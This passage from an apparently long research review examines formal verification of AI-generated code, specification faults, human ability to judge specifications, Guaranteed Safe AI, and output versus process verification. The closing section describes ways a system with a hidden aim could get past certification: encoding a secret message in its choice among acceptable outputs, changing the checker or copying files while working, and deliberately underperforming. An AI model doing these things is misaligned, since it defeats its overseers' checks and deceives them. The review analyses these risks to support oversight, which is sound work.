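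| Works and draws no alert | 10.0% → 57.1% | 43.3% → 44.8% |

On RiskyPy, the alerts broke some programs but increased the number that were both working and secure, a tradeoff similar to the one in the opening example. The gain is approximate because a language model judged security, and the two human experts who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 66% of it.

On BaxBench, most of the damage came from one Semgrep rule, which flags servers set to accept connections from other machines. The task required that setting. In 79 of the 83 cases where this alert interrupted a program that would otherwise have worked, the models removed the setting, despite the instruction to put the task first. Many of the servers then became unreachable, which is largely why the share that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%.

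The bottom row of the table shows why a developer should not measure the benefit with the same tool that gives the advice. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 47 points, but the share that were working and secure rose by only 12. When Semgrep raises no alert, it is only abstaining, and its alerts were not very informative either. Across the three models, between 39% and 52% of the working RiskyPy programs that it or a similar tool flagged were judged safe.

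Weaker models lost more capability. Two older Qwen models could usually swap one library for another but often broke the program when a fix required reorganising it. For Qwen2.5-72B on RiskyPy, the share of working programs fell from 82.6% to 62.6%, and the share that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 34.7% to 30.6%.

With this method, DeepSeek wrote 1.7 times as much text on RiskyPy as it did without alerts. Two methods with similar gains, which repeatedly rewrite the whole program, needed 9.8 and 18.3 times as much. But writing a program with this method took 9.6 times as long because Semgrep ran after every line.

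Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before they reach the model. A fuller specification would also help. If it had required the server to be reachable, the checker could have rejected the "repaired" version.

### Can a system that never errs match human reasoning?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that a system cannot have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

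- A system is *accurate* if it answers every question correctly or abstains, like a sound checker that can also refute.
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at *human level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system *A* reads programs and reports whether they always finish. The proof builds a program *G* around it. *G* takes another program *P* and a record *T* of a run of *A*, and works as follows:

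1. *G* checks whether *T* is a genuine record of *A* examining *P* and concluding that *P* always finishes. If not, *G* stops.
2. If it is, *G* runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and returns something different from the result.

If *A* is accurate, *G* always finishes, because it runs *P* only when *A* has concluded that *P* finishes. But *A* can never reach this conclusion about *G*. If it did, we could give *G* its own text and the record of that run as input. *G* would then run itself on the same input and have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible. So *A* must abstain on *G*, even though people who trust *A* can prove *G* correct.

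Extending *A* to accept *G* creates a new system with its own *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for other properties of programs, such as never entering a harmful state. In a version with a time limit, the problem has a short proof, but the number of steps *A* would need is almost the size of the problem. Letting *A* give probabilities doesn't help either. If *A* always finishes and its probabilities are right to within 0.25, it still always abstains on some program that finishes at least 99% of the time.

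The theorem limits coverage, as Rice's theorem does, but it doesn't show that training for coverage makes a model less capable. Under these definitions, a system falls short of human level if it leaves one problem unsolved, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of interesting ones. The people in the proof also have an advantage, because they may assume that *A* never errs. For ordinary code, the loss in capability is probably close to zero, since nobody needs *G* to get a job done. The loss might matter more for agents that run their own checker and act on its verdicts, and Panigrahy and Sharan consider this behavior plausible for general-purpose systems.

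### The unmeasured cost for code

For programs, the effect on capability depends on what the model changes. If it only adds annotations, as in Ma and colleagues' annotation-repair task, no correct program can become wrong, but the output is longer and running the checker takes time. If the model also writes the code, it might learn to avoid efficient methods that are hard to prove correct, or get worse at problems for which it rarely finds a proof.

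The training studies with Dafny, Verus and Nagini mostly measured acceptance, which can hide a loss of capability. In the opening example, acceptance rises from 63% to 84% while the model gets worse at programming. The closest evidence against such a loss comes from Ma and colleagues' experiment with real software problems, where working patches increased, but the reward there included test results.

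To measure how much coverage reduces capability, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same amount of computation. One copy's reward would depend only on tests, and the other's on both tests and a checker. The developer would then have both copies write programs for new problems, including some with no formal specification, and use a much larger set of hidden tests to estimate how many of each copy's programs were correct. The difference between those two numbers would be the legibility tax for code. Timing the correct programs would also show whether the copy trained with the checker had learned to write slower ones.

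## Does checkable output help people oversee AI?

When a sound checker accepts an output, nobody has to read the output to know that it meets its specification. Someone still has to judge whether the specification captures what people wanted, which is easy to get wrong even for a list-sorting routine.

### What a sorting specification can leave out

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, illustrates the value of proof with a sorting algorithm. People can rely on it because a proof shows that the result is in order for every allowed input. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and the obvious ways of writing this are too weak. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

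| Specification | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| Also, the same values occur in the input and the output | 1, 3 |
| Also, the input and the output have the same length | 1, 1, 3 |
| The output is in order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | none |

Even the last version allows a program that takes a year to finish. If the items are emails sorted by date, it also allows emails with the same date to appear in any order. Whether their order matters depends on what the list is for, and no checker can determine that from the program.

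### How well do models write specifications?

Most people describe what they want in ordinary language, so a model may have to write the specification as well as the program. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested how well models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They converted each specification into runnable code and tested it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Some of the inputs came from contestants' attempts to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%, though newer models probably do better. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

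One of their examples asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. They give four faulty specifications, which have different consequences:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the list has no repeated values | A program that fails on repeated values can pass |
| Doesn't assume that the list is sorted | The usual fast search can't pass, because it relies on the order |
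| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | No program can pass |
| Allows any position that holds the number | A program that returns a later position can pass |

The second and third faults waste effort, but they become apparent when the checker fails to accept a good program. The first and last can go unnoticed. Asking another model to review the specifications only partly helps, since a model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

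In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that could be evaluated. Only 42.3% of these also passed three further checks, which looked for empty specifications, tried test cases and compared the specification with a reference. Many of the others failed only because Verus could not prove that their specifications matched the reference. This is an abstention, so those specifications may still be correct. For about 24% of the accepted results, there was firmer evidence of a fault, usually a failed test case.

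One accepted specification, for a routine that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the routine could return [9] and still meet the specification. People make the same kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. The reference for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the answer to be in the array. The omission was noticed because eleven specifications written by five different models all included this requirement.

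A higher acceptance rate doesn't guarantee better specifications. With the same model, one method got 20.6 percentage points more tasks accepted than another, but the two methods' specifications matched the references about equally often.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied specifications that language models wrote for VeriFast, a checker for C programs that manage memory. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions they wrote, but VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the 303 functions. Most errors came from the models' poor knowledge of VeriFast's rules about memory.

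Preserving the intended behaviour has limited value if the original specification was incomplete. Fan and colleagues' introductory example is a routine that adds an item to the end of a list. Its specification requires the input and the result to be lists that don't loop back on themselves, so a routine that returned the list unchanged would pass. The example also has 34 lines of definitions and proof annotations for 16 lines of code, and the reader has to find the two lines that state what the routine must do.

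### Can people spot a faulty specification?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which states what must hold at which times. Participants had to decide whether every movement a specification allowed would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no movement could satisfy the specification.

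Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when one allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu told MIT News that the specifications were much shorter than those of any real system.

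In a follow-up with 55 people, also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), participants only had to choose between "valid" and "invalid", and they were right 65% of the time. Some first had to produce example movements that supported their answer. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with this step and 62% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judging examples chosen by a computer seems to work better. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that finds cases on which several candidate specifications disagree (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). The user only has to say whether each case should be allowed, and PICK eliminates the candidates that don't fit the answers.

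PICK was tested on text patterns and on rules about who may access which files. People who chose by reading the candidates were right 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the problem. People who judged only examples were right 58% to 84% of the time, and the improvement was statistically significant on four of the seven problems. In a problem about calendar dates, all of the candidates were wrong. This was noticed by 26% of those who read the candidates and 66% of those who judged examples.

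An example would expose the sorting fault too, since few people would approve of 3, 1, 3 becoming 1, 3, even if they had missed the omission in a formula. But PICK works only when a computer can calculate where two specifications differ, which isn't possible for program specifications in general. Running the specifications on selected inputs, as Agarwal and colleagues did, is a partial substitute. Comparing candidates also won't reveal an omission they all share.

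The remaining evidence is weaker. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated model-written specifications about as highly as reference ones, but they gave opinions rather than looking for planted faults. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, 44% of participants found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy.

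None of these studies compared reading a specification with reading the code it describes, so they don't show that specifications are harder to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, which proposed that people read a short specification instead of the code, includes a plan to test how well engineers and models understand five specifications in two formal languages. The test has no results yet.

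### Does a "verified" label make reviewers careless?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether checkable output helps people oversee AI. The closest evidence comes from *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes an experiment with 28 participants. Telling developers that a language model had written some code changed how they inspected it and increased some kinds of checking. Since a label can affect how carefully people check, a different label might make them less careful.

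Research on other kinds of AI advice suggests that checkable output could either help or hinder human oversight. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. A checker's acceptance makes the rest of the review easier by leaving less to check, but it may also make a mistake seem less likely.

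Once a proof has ruled out memory errors, a reviewer can safely save time by not looking for them, but still needs to check the specification. A label that states what was proved, such as "proved: the result is in order", might therefore be safer than "verified", because it gives the reader a chance to notice what the proof doesn't cover.

### Allowing for a reviewer's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues have a person test a model's claim with a series of small checks, and they prove guarantees that allow for errors by the person. The guarantees require knowing, for each check, how often it would miss a false claim if the person did it correctly and how often the person does it incorrectly.

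Take the earlier case, in which a check misses a false claim half the time and the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes one check at most 52% of the time. If the model always answers adequately, the limits for a whole review are:

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
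|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 88.6% |

Only a review of exactly five checks is certain to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With a 3% error rate, no number of checks is certain to meet both targets. More checks also leave the reviewer less effort for each one and cause fatigue, which can raise the error rate. Splitting one large check into several small ones therefore helps only if each small one is much easier.

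Zhang and colleagues' study had no human participants, so anyone who uses the method must find the error rates elsewhere. The participants in Siu and colleagues' study were wrong more than half the time, so they would be far too unreliable for the method. It also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "this schedule has no conflicts." A claim like "this specification covers everything we care about" may not qualify.

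### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI safety on proofs about what AI systems do. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an action affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a checker, which shows that the system or its output meets the specification in that world model. The result may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The paper includes earlier work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro on the ambitious idea of using world models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics.

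Their main argument is that tests can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its precautions within a day. A system might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. A proof about an output would also hold whatever system produced it, even one that nobody understands.

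#### Is an adequate world model possible?

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least 0.999^*n*. This lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee becomes weak for an agent that works for a long time.

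They also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that accurate models can't exist, but the AI's model might be encoded in a neural network in a form a checker could not use. Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

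People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of things a person might do, much as the driving checkers allow for every legal movement of another car. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the co-authors, a critic asked how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology. A set wide enough to include every reaction to a message would include harmful ones, so the checker could accept hardly any messages, but a narrower set would make the guarantee depend on a theory of how people react.

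Learned world models might fill some of the gaps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learned world models whose error could be measured, and argues that agents should refine such models as they work. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and updates.

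#### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably determine what a model believes.

They suggest using narrower substitutes where possible. A system that designs medicines, for example, could have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. For broader concepts, a logical specification could use a neural network to recognise the concept, but that part of the specification would again have the weaknesses of a learned checker. Alternatively, people could audit a specification that an AI system had assembled from smaller parts, but they would have to notice omissions, which the participants in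 the capture-the-flag studies did badly.

#### How much of what matters does it cover?

The same critic asked what share of economically valuable work could have a formal specification. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate, but it is possible to sort common goals by how far a specification can express them:

| Goal | Is there a usable specification? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
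| A program makes no memory errors | Yes, the same one for many programs | The description of the machine and language |
| A theorem is true | Yes, a new one each time | The statement and its definitions |
| A routine computes the right result | Often, a new one each time | Whether a requirement is missing |
| A car causes no collision | Yes, given a traffic model | What other drivers might do |
| An agent doesn't leak private data | Partly, as rules about data flows | The labels, and leaks by other routes |
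| An agent follows a company's policy | Partly, as rules about actions | Whether the rules capture the policy |
| A patch solves a user's problem | So far, only for a simplified model of the patch | Whether the model matches the patch |
| Advice is honest, harmless and not manipulative | No | Almost everything |

People are more likely to notice an omission in a specification that many programs share than in one written for a single task, because more people use the shared one. A specification for one routine may have only one reader, who is probably inclined to approve it.

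Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the upper rows. In the vericoding benchmark, which Tegmark co-authored, models wrote accepted programs for most of the Dafny tasks. Work on the eBPF verifier, driving and airline agents also shows that exact checkers can be useful in well-defined settings. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the bottom row. One commenter in the same online discussion calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". Another thinks that much of the programme is premature but that AI could help to secure software. The evidence so far supports this narrower aim of helping to secure software.

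### Checking the output or the process behind it

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to gain confidence in an AI system's work. Output-focused verification examines the work itself, while process-focused verification examines what produced it, such as the system's training or internal workings. Carlsmith sees much of the alignment problem as dealing with changes in how far people can rely on output-focused verification.

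Checkable outputs extend the first kind to work that people could not judge by reading. People can then use what they have confirmed to judge things that are harder to check, a strategy Carlsmith calls "epistemic bootstrapping".

Proving things about the process is harder. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal argues that no procedure can certify every aligned system, reject every misaligned one and finish in a reasonable time, if alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs. Part of the argument uses a system that takes an input from 0 to 1 and answers 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a finite set of tests may not tell them apart. This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone, but a checker that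 could read the system's code would find the threshold there. The other part of the argument, which relies on the difficulty of analysing a neural network exactly, is a stronger objection for large networks. Carlsmith doubts that proof is the right standard for judging AI systems, since a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

Certifying individual outputs avoids this problem, because the checker can abstain on any output it can't decide. But certification doesn't address several risks that come from the system producing the outputs.

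- *Choosing among acceptable outputs.* A specification usually allows many outputs, and a system with a hidden aim can pick the one that suits it. If a sorting routine may put five emails with the same date in any order, there are 120 possible orders, enough to carry a secret message of almost seven bits. Requiring the routine to keep such emails in their original order would remove this channel, but somebody has to think of it first.
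- *Acting outside the check.* A proof that a program is correct places no limit on what the agent does while writing it, such as copying files or changing the checker. Separate controls have to cover those actions.
- *Holding back.* A system might be able to prove that a program is safe but send it without a proof, or deliberately write a worse program that still passes. The checker would abstain in the first case and accept in the second, exactly as it would if the system had done its best.
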